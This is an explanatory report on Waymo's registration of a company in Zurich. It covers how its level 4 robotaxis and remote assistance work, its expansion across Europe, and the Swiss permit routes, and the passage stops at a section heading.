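# Waymo's registration in Zurich and the prospects for robotaxis in Europe's old cities

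## What is Waymo, and how does its driverless taxi work?

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, driverless cars that passengers book by app. It is owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and based in Mountain View, California. As of October 2026, it carried the public only in the United States, but in August 2026 the press reported that it had registered a limited liability company in Zurich, Waymo Switzerland GmbH. The news raised the questions of what a robotaxi service would need before it could start there and whether the narrow streets of Europe's old cities would hinder it.

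### From Google project to company

Google started its self-driving car project in January 2009, drawing on a Stanford University team that had entered driverless cars in races. Google spent $1.1 billion on the project up to 2015. That autumn, a blind man rode through Austin, Texas, in a car with no steering wheel, no pedals and no test driver aboard. The project became a separate company called Waymo in December 2016. Its first regular service was in the eastern suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. According to Waymo (2022), selected riders began using the cars there in 2017, and the public could ride with nobody at the wheel from 2020.

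Waymo, once backed only by Alphabet, raised $16 billion in February 2026 in a funding round that included outside investors and valued it at $126 billion. In October it took out its first loan, for $5 billion. Waymo's own earnings or losses are hard to determine because Alphabet reports them together with those of several smaller businesses under the heading "Other Bets". Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, puts the division's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $372 million and its operating loss at $2.05 billion.

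Hong gives the number of cities as 15 at the end of October 2026, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*, gives 13 service areas in mid-November. Part of the difference is probably due to neighbouring cities that share one service area, as San Francisco and San José do.

Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes. A Bloomberg breakdown dated 1 September 2026, cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), adds up to at least 3,800 cars. More than 1,200 were around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, while Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which had just opened, had a few dozen each. The smallest service areas covered about 50 square miles (130 square kilometres). By 20 October the fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 cars, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Unnamed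 people told the news site Semafor about the plan for 20,000 cars.

Stumpf also gives more than half a million paid rides a week, up from the 400,000 that Waymo announced in February. Herger's guess of four million a month, nearly double Stumpf's figure, is unsound because it starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area alone. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses state regulator's data that imply a lower monthly average for all of California in July and August. September was the state's record month, with 1,528,823 rides, or about 357,000 a week.

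Waymo's own figure for total trips is out of date. *Servus München* (2026), the company's announcement of 25 August, gives "over 20 million", the same number as in February. At 400,000 rides a week, Waymo must have added about ten million trips in that half-year, so the true total was probably above 30 million by late August.

### What level 4 means

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. Many new cars reach level 2, which is driver assistance. The system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to watch the road the whole time and step in when the system makes a mistake. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" needs this constant supervision despite its name, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey.

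Waymo's robotaxis are at level 4, which means that the system does all the driving within set limits and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. A level 2 car only assists the driver. Even if it has driven a thousand kilometres without a mistake, it still needs an attentive driver to catch its errors, whereas a level 4 car may have nobody in the front seats. The level reflects who must handle failures rather than how well the car drives, so a shuttle that runs along a single street at walking pace can also be level 4, provided that it can handle its own failures there.

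The "set limits" are called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. Waymo's limits have both widened and narrowed over time. Its cars used freeways in five of the 13 service areas until the company withdrew them from all US freeways in November 2026. The limits long excluded snow, which kept the service in warm places. Electrek credits the newest version of the system with opening up snowier cities. Good performance in Phoenix is therefore only weak evidence of how a robotaxi would perform in a city with different streets and winters.

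### One ride, step by step

A passenger requests a trip in the app, unlocks the car with the app when it arrives, and can follow the car's actions on a display. Many times a second during the ride, the software works out where the car is and what surrounds it, estimates what other road users will do next, and picks a path.

The raw material comes from the sensors. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidar units, six radar units and a set of microphones for its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views of up to 500 metres all around the car. The overlap is there because every kind of sensor has a weakness:

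- Cameras supply colour and lettering, which the software needs for traffic lights and signs. Dirt, rain and ice can blind them, so Waymo has built in cleaning systems.
- Lidar sends out laser beams and measures the reflections, which gives a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings even in the dark. Short-range units measure distances to the centimetre, useful beside a cyclist or an opening car door.
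- Radar does the same job with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it gives the speed of an object as well as its distance, and it keeps working in rain and snow.
- Microphones pick up sirens and the direction they come from, often before the fire engine is in view.

These descriptions come from Waymo (2026), a post that introduces the new system to the public and contains no test results. Backing up one sensor with another is sound enough in principle, but the post does not show how well it works in heavy snow.

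Before Waymo opens a service, it maps the streets in far more detail than a navigation app needs, including lanes, kerbs, crossings and traffic lights. The software compares sensor data with this map to work out where the car is within its lane. Because the map already contains the fixed layout of a junction, the software can concentrate on whatever is moving or has changed. The car relies on its sensors to detect things that aren't on the map, such as roadworks or a delivery van on the pavement.

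Prediction is harder because people's intentions are not visible. A cyclist coming up behind a parked van may brake or swing out into the robotaxi's lane, and the van's door may open. The software estimates how likely each of these is and looks for a path that is safe in all the likely cases, perhaps by slowing down and leaving more room at the side. It then turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. The whole process repeats a fraction of a second later, when the cyclist has moved.

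After the passenger gets out, the car drives empty to its next customer, a parking place or a depot. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's cars in California had no rider aboard for 47.9% of the miles they drove between July and September 2026.

### When something fails

If the system can no longer drive safely, for example because a sensor has failed or the situation is outside its limits, it must stop the car on its own. International rules require this manoeuvre of highly automated vehicles, according to *Between a breakthrough and key security issues*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW). An expert group at the academy has listed about 30 possible triggers for it.

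A stopped car is safer than one that drives on blindly, but it can still be a nuisance or a hazard. The manoeuvre usually involves pulling over, which requires space at the side of the road. Björn Lindner, who runs innovation at the Swiss haulier Planzer and has tested a driverless delivery van in Bern, told SATW that an abrupt stop in city traffic must remain a last resort because it holds everyone up. The car also generally needs outside help to get back into traffic.

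### The people who remain

The rules and trials often involve two kinds of human helper. A safety driver is a trained person in the car who can take over while the system drives. Waymo calls its safety drivers "autonomous specialists" and uses them in testing but not in its regular service. A remote operator supervises one or more driverless vehicles from outside and helps when they are stuck.

Waymo's remote staff supervise less than that definition suggests. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they do not watch the cars continuously. When the driving system meets something unclear, it sends them a question, and it can use or reject their answer. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any one time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, or somewhat fewer counting only the cars on the road. In Planzer's trial in Bern, each vehicle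 has its own remote supervisor.

Stumpf writes that Waymo needs "teleoperators" to steer its cars. Waymo denies that its remote workers can do this, with one exception. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that a US-based team that deals with crashes and other incidents can move a car that has already stopped. Waymo's account deserves more weight because it is more specific than Stumpf's passing remark and the company gave it in answer to questions from Congress.

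The senator's staff asked seven companies how often remote operators step in, and all seven refused to say. The Californian data now at least partly answer the question for Waymo. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops with remote help between July and September 2026, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 330 kilometres. Waymo's cars evidently do nearly all their driving unaided, but such stops would happen daily in a city with thousands of rides a day.

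About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences. Their messages take 0.25 seconds to arrive, compared with 0.15 seconds from the American centres. The senator's report cites research finding that a delay of 0.3 seconds could make remote driving dangerous, but that research concerns people who steer from a distance, so it has little bearing on staff who only answer questions. A school bus incident raises more serious doubts about the reliability of remote advice. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote operator supplied wrong information. One case cannot show how common this is, but it does show that the system cannot be relied on to reject bad advice.

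### The cars

Waymo fits its sensors and computers to other manufacturers' vehicles at a factory in Mesa, Arizona, where it wants to increase output to tens of thousands of cars a year. The older cars in its fleet are electric Jaguar I-PACEs with the fifth-generation system, which has 29 cameras and five lidar units. The sixth generation uses fewer sensors, and Electrek reports a target of under $20,000 for its hardware. The cost matters a good deal because Waymo wants five times as many cars.

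The first vehicle with the new system is the Ojai, a four-seat electric minivan. Waymo developed it with Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese car group Geely, under a partnership that began in 2021 (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides*, 2026). The van has a flat floor, a low step and doors that open like a lift's. All riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles have been able to get one since 19 August 2026 (Washenko, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, 2026). A version of Hyundai's IONIQ 5 is to follow in large numbers.

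In an old city centre, the width of these cars matters more than their doors. The standard Jaguar and Hyundai are both about 1.9 metres wide, excluding mirrors and Waymo's sensors. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) describes the Ojai's cabin at length but doesn't give the car's width.

### How Waymo opens a new city

Waymo follows much the same steps in every city. Employees first drive the cars by hand to map the city. Then the cars drive themselves with a specialist at the wheel. Once Waymo is satisfied with the results, it removes the specialist and lets its employees ride. It then opens the service to the public, often by inviting a few customers at a time.

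Waymo now completes the last steps before a public launch quickly. Phoenix took three years to get from its first selected riders to driverless rides for the public. In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, Waymo announced driverless rides for employees in early July 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and began to admit the public on 1 September. Mapping and supervised driving came before those eight weeks. Transport Topics' *Waymo Robotaxi Push Reaches Germany* puts that earlier phase at months, if not years, and notes that the recent American launches went faster where regulations were permissive. In Munich, the first cars were due on the streets within weeks of the August announcement, and Waymo aims to open to the public towards the end of 2027, well over a year later.

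## What did Waymo register in Zurich, and what does that tell us?

Waymo registered a separate Swiss company, Waymo Switzerland GmbH, whose stated business is carrying passengers in autonomous vehicles. The company was in Zurich's commercial register by 10 August 2026. It gives Waymo a legal entity that can hire people, sign contracts and apply for permits in Switzerland. The registration is little more than preparation, since up to early December 2026 Waymo had named no Swiss test area or starting date, and there was no report that it had applied for a permit.

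### The entry in the register

*Waymo зарегистрировала компанию в Швейцарии для запуска роботакси* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a news item on the Russian technology site iXBT, is the fullest account of the entry. The company's purpose, according to the Zurich register, which it cites, is passenger transport and related mobility services with autonomous vehicles. The registered address is on Gustav-Gull-Platz, near the Langstrasse district, and is shared with Google Switzerland.

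Darth Sahara gives no date of entry, share capital or signatories for Waymo Switzerland, though Swiss register entries normally include all three. The signatories would be the most useful, because their names might show whether Waymo already has a manager in Zurich. Swiss law requires at least one signatory who lives in Switzerland, but that person can be an outside lawyer. Rydera AG, which is to run a robotaxi fleet in Zurich for Uber and the Chinese company WeRide, entered the register in May 2026. The copy of its entry at onlineinfo.ch lists four signatories, who must sign in pairs, and their places of residence.

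The capital would probably reveal less. A GmbH needs at least 20,000 francs, which is exactly what Uber's food delivery company in Zurich has, according to graph.swiss' *Uber Eats Switzerland GmbH*. Waymo put €100,000 into its French company, according to *Waymo registers France and Spain entities as European robotaxi push widens* (Alvarez, 2026). Even the larger sum would buy a few cars at most. The parent can add money whenever it likes, so a small capital wouldn't show that Waymo plans to stay small.

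These details are second-hand, because Darth Sahara credits another website rather than the register itself. The company's existence is better supported. The Swiss news site Watson reported the registration on the same day, and Waymo confirmed to the trade publication Zag Daily that it had registered a Swiss subsidiary, according to Holt (2026), in *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*. The purpose and address also fit what Waymo had done two months earlier in Munich, where it registered Waymo Germany GmbH at Google's office.

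Google employs thousands of people in Zurich, many of them engineers, so a Waymo company at Google's address could have been a research office. The stated purpose makes that less likely, since a research office does not need to carry passengers. But it is weak evidence of a specific plan for Zurich. Vimal (2026) reports in *Waymo forms German unit ahead of possible European expansion* that the German company's purpose is autonomous ride-hailing, together with services that may support similar offerings by third parties. Alvarez describes the French company's purpose in almost the same words. Waymo apparently uses a standard text, and a purpose clause only sets out what a company may do.

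The address is just as routine. Uber Eats Switzerland, for example, has its registered office at another Uber company in Zurich. A robotaxi service needs a depot to charge, clean and repair its cars, but the location of Google's offices doesn't indicate where Waymo might put one.

### A company, not a branch

*Robotaxi-Firma Waymo meldet Niederlassung in Zürich an* (Kotas, 2026), published by Watson on 10 August, reported that Waymo had registered a "Niederlassung" in Zurich. In everyday German the word covers almost any local office of a business, including a subsidiary, so translating it as "branch" would be misleading here. A branch in the legal sense, a *Zweigniederlassung*, has its own place of business and its own entry in the register but remains part of the company that set it up. A GmbH is a separate company, even when a single foreign parent owns all of it.

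The registered name is enough to show whether Waymo set up a branch or a subsidiary. Under Swiss law, a foreign company's branch must use the parent's name, add the locations of the head office and the branch, and explicitly identify itself as a branch. A Waymo branch would have a name like "Waymo LLC, Mountain View, Zurich Branch". Register entries also distinguish the two forms. In a typical purpose clause, reproduced by onlineinfo.ch, a company reserves the right to set up "Zweigniederlassungen und Tochtergesellschaften" (branches and subsidiaries). The official notice for a newly registered GmbH describes it as "rechtsfähig", meaning it can have its own rights and duties.

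| | GmbH | Branch of a foreign company |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Creditors can normally claim only on the GmbH's own assets | Creditors can claim on the assets of the whole foreign company |
| Hiring | The GmbH is the employer | The foreign company is the employer |
| Contracts | The GmbH is the party to the contract | The foreign company is the party, even if a local manager signs |
| Permit applications | The GmbH can apply in its own name and takes on the duties attached to the permit | The foreign company applies and takes on the duties |

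The choice between a GmbH and a branch matters most for liability. Suppose Waymo Switzerland rented a depot and later closed with rent unpaid. The landlord could claim on whatever the GmbH still owned, but normally not on Waymo in California unless the parent had given a guarantee. If Waymo had registered a branch instead, the landlord would have a claim against the American company from the start.

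The legal form would matter much less to people hurt in a crash. Swiss law makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries the vehicle causes. It also requires insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Waymo's California company could also face claims as the developer of the driving system, whichever company was the cars' keeper.

For hiring, contracts and permits, a GmbH and a branch differ mainly in whose name appears on the documents. A branch could also employ test drivers or rent a garage, so Waymo's choice of a GmbH doesn't show more commitment to Zurich than opening a branch would have. Many foreign groups choose a subsidiary just to keep local debts away from the parent. The GmbH also doesn't have to start a service, and it can exist for years without staff or cars.

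### From Parmelin's ride to the August reports

Waymo had found some political support in Switzerland before the registration became news. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president in 2026, took a test ride in one of its robotaxis during a trip to North America. He was "begeistert" (delighted), according to *SVP-Nationalrat will Robotaxis in die Schweiz holen* (Hubacher, 2026). The presidency rotates each year among the seven members of the Federal Council, the national government, and gives the holder no power to approve vehicles. Albert Rösti, the transport minister, matters more because the Swiss Federal Roads Office (FEDRO) belongs to his department. Hubacher describes Rösti as open to self-driving taxis.

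Franz Grüter, who was campaigning for Waymo, sits in the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, for the right-wing Swiss People's Party, to which Parmelin and Rösti also belong. On 2 August the Sunday newspaper SonntagsZeitung reported on Parmelin's ride and on Grüter's efforts to bring Waymo to Switzerland. FEDRO told the paper that it had so far received no information from Waymo about its plans. This account of the article comes from Sauvain's *Robotaxis in Switzerland*, a commentary for the Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility, which promotes automated driving but takes no position on whether any particular operator should come.

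Part of Grüter's case is that automated services could help rural public transport, two thirds of which he describes as unprofitable. The idea has some logic, since a bus with few passengers earns little to cover its driver's wages. Sauvain objects that this is a different business from the robotaxi services now running in dense cities abroad, and that nobody has demonstrated it at scale. The objection seems right. Waymo's record comes from large American cities, it registered its Swiss company in the country's largest city, and nothing in the registration suggests that it intends to replace village buses.

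SonntagsZeitung also quoted a figure of around 100 vehicles, which readers could easily have mistaken for a planned Waymo fleet. Sauvain traces the figure to a roadmap the association published in May 2026. The roadmap lists what the association thinks Switzerland needs by 2030 for automated transport to establish itself: about 50 robotaxis, 30 buses and at least 15 goods vehicles. The total of about 95 covers many projects, including some that have already ended, and is not a forecast of demand.

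According to Darth Sahara, the Zurich daily Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ) reported on 8 August that neither Waymo nor Uber had applied to FEDRO for a robotaxi pilot. Kotas and Darth Sahara each reported on the new company on 10 August.

The German precedent makes it doubtful that Grüter's campaign brought Waymo to Zurich, even though these reports came only eight days after the SonntagsZeitung article. On 28 April, Waymo's finance chief signed papers authorising agents in Frankfurt to set up the German company, according to The Road to Autonomy's *Waymo's German Expansion Started Months Before Anyone Noticed*. The company entered the register 48 days later, on 15 June. If the Swiss company took about as long, Waymo had decided on it by late June, well before the article appeared. Grüter may have been in touch with Waymo earlier, so some influence is possible. But Waymo was setting up companies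 in several European countries that summer, and a Swiss one would fit that programme without Grüter's help.

### What follows from the registration

Waymo presumably has some interest in running a service in Zurich, since it set up a company there for autonomous passenger transport. It is harder to judge how much, because a GmbH costs little for a company that raised $16 billion this year. Ben (2026), in *Kommen die Robotaxis bald auch nach Deutschland?*, made a similar point in June about Waymo's German company. He called its founding a preparatory step that would let Waymo hire staff, form partnerships and later apply for permits, and warned readers not to expect driverless taxis soon.

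Two months later, Waymo announced its Munich service. The German registration was an early sign of a real project, which is the best reason to take the Swiss one seriously. Still, a Zurich service may take a while. Waymo plans to open in Munich in late 2027, about a year and a half after the German company entered the register. The same interval would put a Zurich opening in early 2028, but this is only an extrapolation, since Waymo has given no Swiss date and the approvals in the two countries differ.

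FEDRO's statements suggest that Waymo's plans for Switzerland are at an early stage. An applicant for a trial would normally talk to the office well before filing anything, and at the beginning of August FEDRO had heard nothing about Waymo's plans. In June, Transport Topics reported that Waymo said it was engaging with officials worldwide. FEDRO's statement is better evidence about Switzerland because it is specific to the country and comes from the office that would have received the information. Waymo may still have spoken to other Swiss authorities.

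The NZZ's finding concerns only pilot permits, the federal permits for limited trials of automated vehicles on public roads. Sauvain explains that since March 2025 a canton, one of Switzerland's 26 member states, can also approve an operating area for driverless vehicles. Darth Sahara leaves out this route and presents pilot trials as the only way to run driverless cars in the country. An application for an operating area would go to the canton rather than FEDRO. This limitation of the NZZ's finding probably matters little in practice, since no canton had approved an operating area by the time Sauvain wrote, and no vehicle had the technical approval that this route also requires.

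Waymo may still intend to operate in Zurich even though it has not applied for approval. Uber and WeRide announced a Zurich robotaxi service on 17 June, subject to federal approval, according to Swissinfo's *Uber and WeRide to bring self-driving taxis to Zurich* (2026). Seven weeks later, Uber had not applied either, according to the NZZ. Companies evidently announce plans for Zurich before they apply for approval, so the fact that Waymo had not contacted FEDRO by early August is only modest evidence against a Swiss plan. A legal ban doesn't explain the lack of contact either, since FEDRO considers that the law would need selective changes at most.

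### Nothing further from Waymo since August

Between September and early December 2026, Waymo took no publicly known step in Switzerland, such as announcing a service, test or partner. After Munich, Waymo used its blog to announce plans for the Madrid region and Toronto, but its latest posts, which run to 28 October, include nothing about Switzerland.

In late August, Zurich was also missing from the list of cities on Waymo's website, which included London and Tokyo. This isn't strong evidence about Waymo's plans, because Munich was missing too, even though the same page already carried news of the launch there.

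The time since registration is slightly better evidence. In Germany, Waymo made its announcement ten weeks after registering. In Spain, where Alvarez dates the registration to mid-June, the gap was longer. In Zurich, Waymo had made no announcement by early December, nearly 17 weeks after registering. It is therefore moving more slowly there than it did in Munich, but two precedents are too few to conclude that it has dropped the idea. It could also have applied for a permit without announcing it, since the last known report on applications is the NZZ's from 8 August.

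In October, without waiting for an application, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the left-wing Alternative List submitted a motion in Zurich's city parliament against robotaxis in general, citing fears of more traffic and serious safety risks (Pejakovic, 2026, *Linke Stadtzürcher Parteien wollen Robotaxis stoppen*). The city could not settle the matter alone, because under the rules Sauvain describes, the canton decides on an operating area after hearing the municipalities concerned.

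Darth Sahara lists the signs of a real market entry: an application to FEDRO, an approved safety programme, a defined test area and a published timetable. Waymo's practice elsewhere suggests that people in Zurich might notice its manually driven mapping cars first. A car driven entirely by a person needs no permit for automated driving, so Waymo could start mapping before applying for anything.

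## How does Zurich fit into Waymo's plans for Europe?

By late October 2026, Waymo had companies in Switzerland (in Zurich), France and the Netherlands, but had not announced a service in any of these countries. It had announced robotaxis for London, Munich and Madrid, but had not opened to the public in any of those cities.

| Country | Waymo company | Service announced | Planned opening | Latest known step |
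|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Since 2019 | London, October 2025 | 2026 | Self-driving tests with a specialist at the wheel since April 2026 |
| Germany | 15 June 2026 | Munich, August 2026 | Towards the end of 2027 | First car seen in the city in September 2026 |
| Spain | Mid-June 2026 | Madrid, October 2026 | 2027 | Manual driving due within weeks of the announcement |
| France | June 2026 | None | None | Company registered |
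| Netherlands | By October 2026 | None | None | Company registered |
| Switzerland | By 10 August 2026 | None | None | Company registered |

### London after a year of preparation

Waymo gained its first European engineering base in December 2019, when it bought Latent Logic, an Oxford company that simulated the behaviour of road users. It announced its London taxi service almost six years later, on 15 October 2025, according to TTNews' *Waymo Plans to Bring Its Driverless Taxis to London in 2026* (2025).

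In its announcement, Waymo (2025) promised driverless rides in 2026 and named Moove as the company that would look after the fleet. Waymo planned to start with a few cars and safety drivers in a 259-square-kilometre area of London, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025). The city of Zurich covers about a third of that area.

Waymo's employees first drove the cars manually for tens of thousands of miles, which helped the company train its software in a simulated London. Waymo (2026) reported that the cars began driving themselves, with specialists at the wheel, in April 2026, six months after the announcement.

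Waymo needs permission under a new British scheme before it can take the specialists out of its cars. Under the older of the two legal routes described in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), Transport for London licenses the car as an ordinary private hire vehicle. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. Uber and the British company Wayve used this route to open London's first self-driving taxi service on 3 September 2026.

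The newer route is the Automated Passenger Services permit, which has been available since 15 May 2026 under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the scheme, which allows trials with nobody in the driver's seat. The permit takes the place of the usual taxi and private hire licences, but Transport for London must consent to any taxi-like service in London.

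Waymo has applied for a British licence, according to a news story quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Is Expanding to Germany* (2026). This is probably the new permit, because the private hire route would not allow the driverless rides Waymo had promised. eWeek's *Waymo Robotaxis Coming to London* also reported that the British transport secretary placed Waymo's plan under the pilot scheme when the company announced it.

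Popa wrote on 4 September that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. Two months earlier, *Waymo et ses taxis autonomes bientôt en France ?* (Lellouche, 2026) had said Waymo would launch in London in September. September passed without a launch, and a public opening before the end of 2026 now looks doubtful. The legal timetable may be part of the reason. Fortune (2025) expected the Act to take full effect only in the second half of 2027, so the permit scheme allows trials before the full system is in place.

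### From paperwork to cars in Munich

Germany is the best comparison for Zurich, because Waymo set up a new company there for passenger transport and the dates of most of its steps are known. In the first known step, Waymo joined the German lobby register, a public list of anyone who tries to influence the federal parliament or government, in June 2024. It was therefore lobbying in Berlin, or at least intended to, two years before it had a German company.

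*Waymo To Start Testing in Munich* (Herger, 2026) dates the company's founding to May, while the register entry is from 15 June. Both dates can be right, since the founders of a German GmbH first sign its articles before a notary, and the company becomes a legal person only once it is registered.

Transport Topics reported in June that there was no indication a German service would start imminently. A Waymo spokesperson, asked about the filing, mentioned plans for London and Tokyo but no German city. On 25 August, 71 days after the registration, Waymo announced Munich, but the service is not planned to open until late 2027, three and a half years after the lobby entry.

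In Munich, Waymo is following its usual steps, beginning with mapping drives. The first car appeared within a month of the announcement. *First Waymo Spotted in Munich* (Herger, 2026) shares a photograph of a Waymo car in a road tunnel on 25 September, with a safety driver aboard. The safety driver was probably driving at such an early stage, though a photograph can't confirm that. If Munich takes as long as London did to get from the announcement to self-driving tests, the tests would begin around the end of February 2027.

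*Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) describes Waymo's agreement of 16 September with Allianz Partners, part of the Munich insurance group Allianz. It covers fleet and liability insurance, digital claims handling, safety research and vehicle recovery. Recovery matters in practice because a stranded robotaxi has no driver to wait for the tow truck. The agreement starts in Germany, and the two companies said they could later extend it to other European markets, which they did not name.

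Berlin may follow Munich. n-tv's *Waymo plant Robotaxi-Start in München und Berlin* (2026) reported on the day of the Allianz agreement that Waymo was working on a start in Munich "und wohl auch in Berlin" (and probably in Berlin too). The headline omits the "probably", and Waymo's announcement covers only Munich, so Berlin is best treated as a reported plan.

Waymo will have competition in Munich from Uber, which announced its plans for the city first, according to Euronews' *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026). Uber's technology partners there are China's Momenta and Israel's Autobrains. BMW, which is based in Munich, is staying out of the business and says it wants to concentrate on private cars, according to Abendzeitung's *Robotaxis in München* (2026). The car industry economist Ferdinand Dudenhöffer suspects that BMW has less flattering reasons for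 staying out.

### The permits Waymo needs in Germany

Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles in regular service since July 2021, and an ordinance of 2022 sets out the procedure. Waymo therefore does not have to wait for a new scheme, as it did in Britain. It does need several approvals from different authorities:

1. For tests of the driving system on public roads, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) grants a testing permit. A person on the spot has to supervise the car throughout. Mapping drives by a human driver do not need this permit.
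2. For driverless service, the KBA must approve the vehicle together with its driving system.
3. The responsible authority of the federal state, in this case Bavaria, must approve the area in which the cars will drive.
4. To carry paying passengers, the operator also needs a licence under the law on passenger transport, usually from the city or district.

The law also requires a remote technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), who checks manoeuvres that the car proposes when it is stuck and must switch off the driving system if necessary. Waymo's remote staff already do something similar to checking manoeuvres when they respond to a car's requests for guidance. Having to switch off the system goes beyond the advisory role Waymo describes, so the company may have to adapt its procedures.

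In its August announcement, Waymo said it was already discussing the approvals with local, state and federal officials, but it did not say it held any of them. The announcement also included supportive statements from two politicians. Christian Hirte, a state secretary in the federal transport ministry, said that the legal framework was in place. Florian Herrmann, who heads the Bavarian State Chancellery, promised to cut red tape and remove regulatory barriers, which implies that some remain.

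German law allows autonomous driving, and the difficulty is getting a particular car approved for particular streets. Lellouche wrote in July that autonomous driving was still far from legal on EU roads, which is too sweeping for Germany.

### Madrid, and the companies without a service

Waymo registered in Germany, France and Spain between 11 and 23 June 2026, according to Lellouche. Developments since then have differed among the three countries.

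Waymo announced its plans for Madrid in October, eight weeks after those for Munich. *Waymo joins Uber and WeRide in Madrid robotaxi race* (Browning, 2026) reports that local specialists were to start driving Jaguars manually and doing technical checks within weeks, and that Waymo plans driverless rides for 2027. Madrid would thus open at about the same time as Munich, or even before it. Waymo's sign-up page for Madrid gives no starting date.

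Competitors are further along there. WeRide, Uber and the local fleet operator Avomo hold Spain's first national permit for level 4 passenger vehicles, which lets them prepare 20 cars in designated parts of Greater Madrid. They expect to start commercial service by the end of 2026 if they meet the remaining requirements. Waymo is therefore unlikely to open the EU's first robotaxi service in Munich, despite the Euronews headline. The permit also shows that Spanish authorities are willing to approve such vehicles, though Waymo will still need their approval for its own car and software.

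Frank McCleary, of the consultancy Arthur D. Little, told Browning that Madrid's roads and regulatory approach may allow faster progress than in more complex markets. He thinks Madrid could be a test of whether the business works, while London is a test of the technology. This distinction could explain why Waymo set an early date for Madrid, but his forecast can't be checked until a company has carried paying passengers there for a while.

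Waymo had not announced a service in France by late October, more than four months after the registration. Clubic's *Waymo ouvre une filiale en France* (2026) reported in July that the robotaxis were getting closer to Paris. That was a natural guess from the French company's office and purpose clause, but Waymo had not named Paris or any other French city. The law does not obviously explain the delay, because France has allowed automated passenger transport on predefined routes or in predefined zones since September 2022, once the organiser has demonstrated its safety.

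Browning also lists a Dutch company. The Netherlands is in the same position as France, with a registration and no announced city.

### What Zurich can learn from the other countries

Waymo has companies in five countries in continental Europe and has announced services in two of them, Germany and Spain, but not in France, the Netherlands or Switzerland. This split is not a good basis for putting Zurich's chances at two in five. All the companies whose founding dates are known are less than a year old, and Waymo may have founded several at once because that was convenient for its lawyers. Waymo may announce services in the remaining countries next, or it may just be keeping the option open at little cost.

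Waymo's silence about Zurich is not yet unusual. In Spain, Waymo made its announcement 17 to 19 weeks after the registration, and the Swiss company had been in the register for about that long by early December. If Waymo still hasn't announced anything by spring 2027, Zurich will look more like France than Spain.

The spokesperson's answer in June is another reason not to read much into Waymo's silence about a city. It did not mention Munich, although Waymo's plans for the city must have been well advanced by then.

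The German lobby entry is harder to compare because Switzerland has no similar federal register, so two years of quiet preparation in Bern could have left no public trace. But FEDRO had received no information about Waymo's plans by early August, whereas Waymo was already talking to officials at every level of government in Germany when it announced Munich that month. This suggests that Switzerland was behind Germany at that point, perhaps by a good deal.

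Waymo's choice of address is slightly better evidence of its plans in Germany than in Switzerland. Google's German company is registered in Hamburg, so Waymo's choice of the Munich office may have been an early hint. Google's main Swiss office is in Zurich, and Waymo would probably have used it whichever Swiss city it had in mind. A national company also doesn't tie Waymo to one place. If the report about Berlin is right, Waymo Germany GmbH will serve two cities nearly 600 kilometres apart by road, and the Swiss company could similarly run cars in Geneva or Basel.

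Zurich's size is probably the best reason not to expect Waymo there soon. The city has about 450,000 inhabitants, compared with about nine million in London, 3.4 million in Madrid and 1.6 million in Munich. Waymo has to pay for mapping, testing and permits before it earns any fares, and it can spread those costs over many more riders in a large city. Zurich's suburbs and high Swiss taxi fares would help offset this disadvantage. An agreement like the one with Allianz could also make a small country cheaper to enter, because Waymo would not have to work out insurance and vehicle recovery from scratch. But Switzerland is outside the EU and has its own approval procedure, so Waymo could not count on saving much time by reusing its German paperwork.

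Uber's presence is weak evidence in the other direction. Uber has announced a robotaxi service in Zurich with WeRide, but competition there evidently wouldn't deter Waymo, which is entering London, Munich and Madrid while Uber builds a robotaxi business in each. This doesn't mean Waymo goes wherever Uber goes, since Uber has also announced Manchester, and large cities attract both companies for the same reasons. The two companies aren't always rivals and work together in Texas and Georgia, but Uber already has another partner in Zurich.

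Judging by London and Munich, the next visible step in Zurich would be an announcement, followed within weeks by cars with people at the wheel. In Munich, Waymo allows about 15 or 16 months between the announcement and the first public rides. On that schedule, even an announcement in December 2026 would move the estimate for Zurich from early 2028 to spring 2028. That estimate is still optimistic, because Waymo has yet to meet an opening date anywhere in Europe and is running late in London, its first European city.

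## What permission would a driverless taxi need in Zurich?

A driverless taxi service in Zurich could get permission by two legal routes. The regular route requires type approval, official confirmation that the car and its driving system meet the technical rules, and the canton must also decide which streets the car may use. The other route is a pilot permit from FEDRO for a limited trial of cars without type approval. Nobody had completed the regular route by August 2026, so every automated driving project in Switzerland relied on the pilot rules, according to Sauvain.

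### What the Road Traffic Act allows

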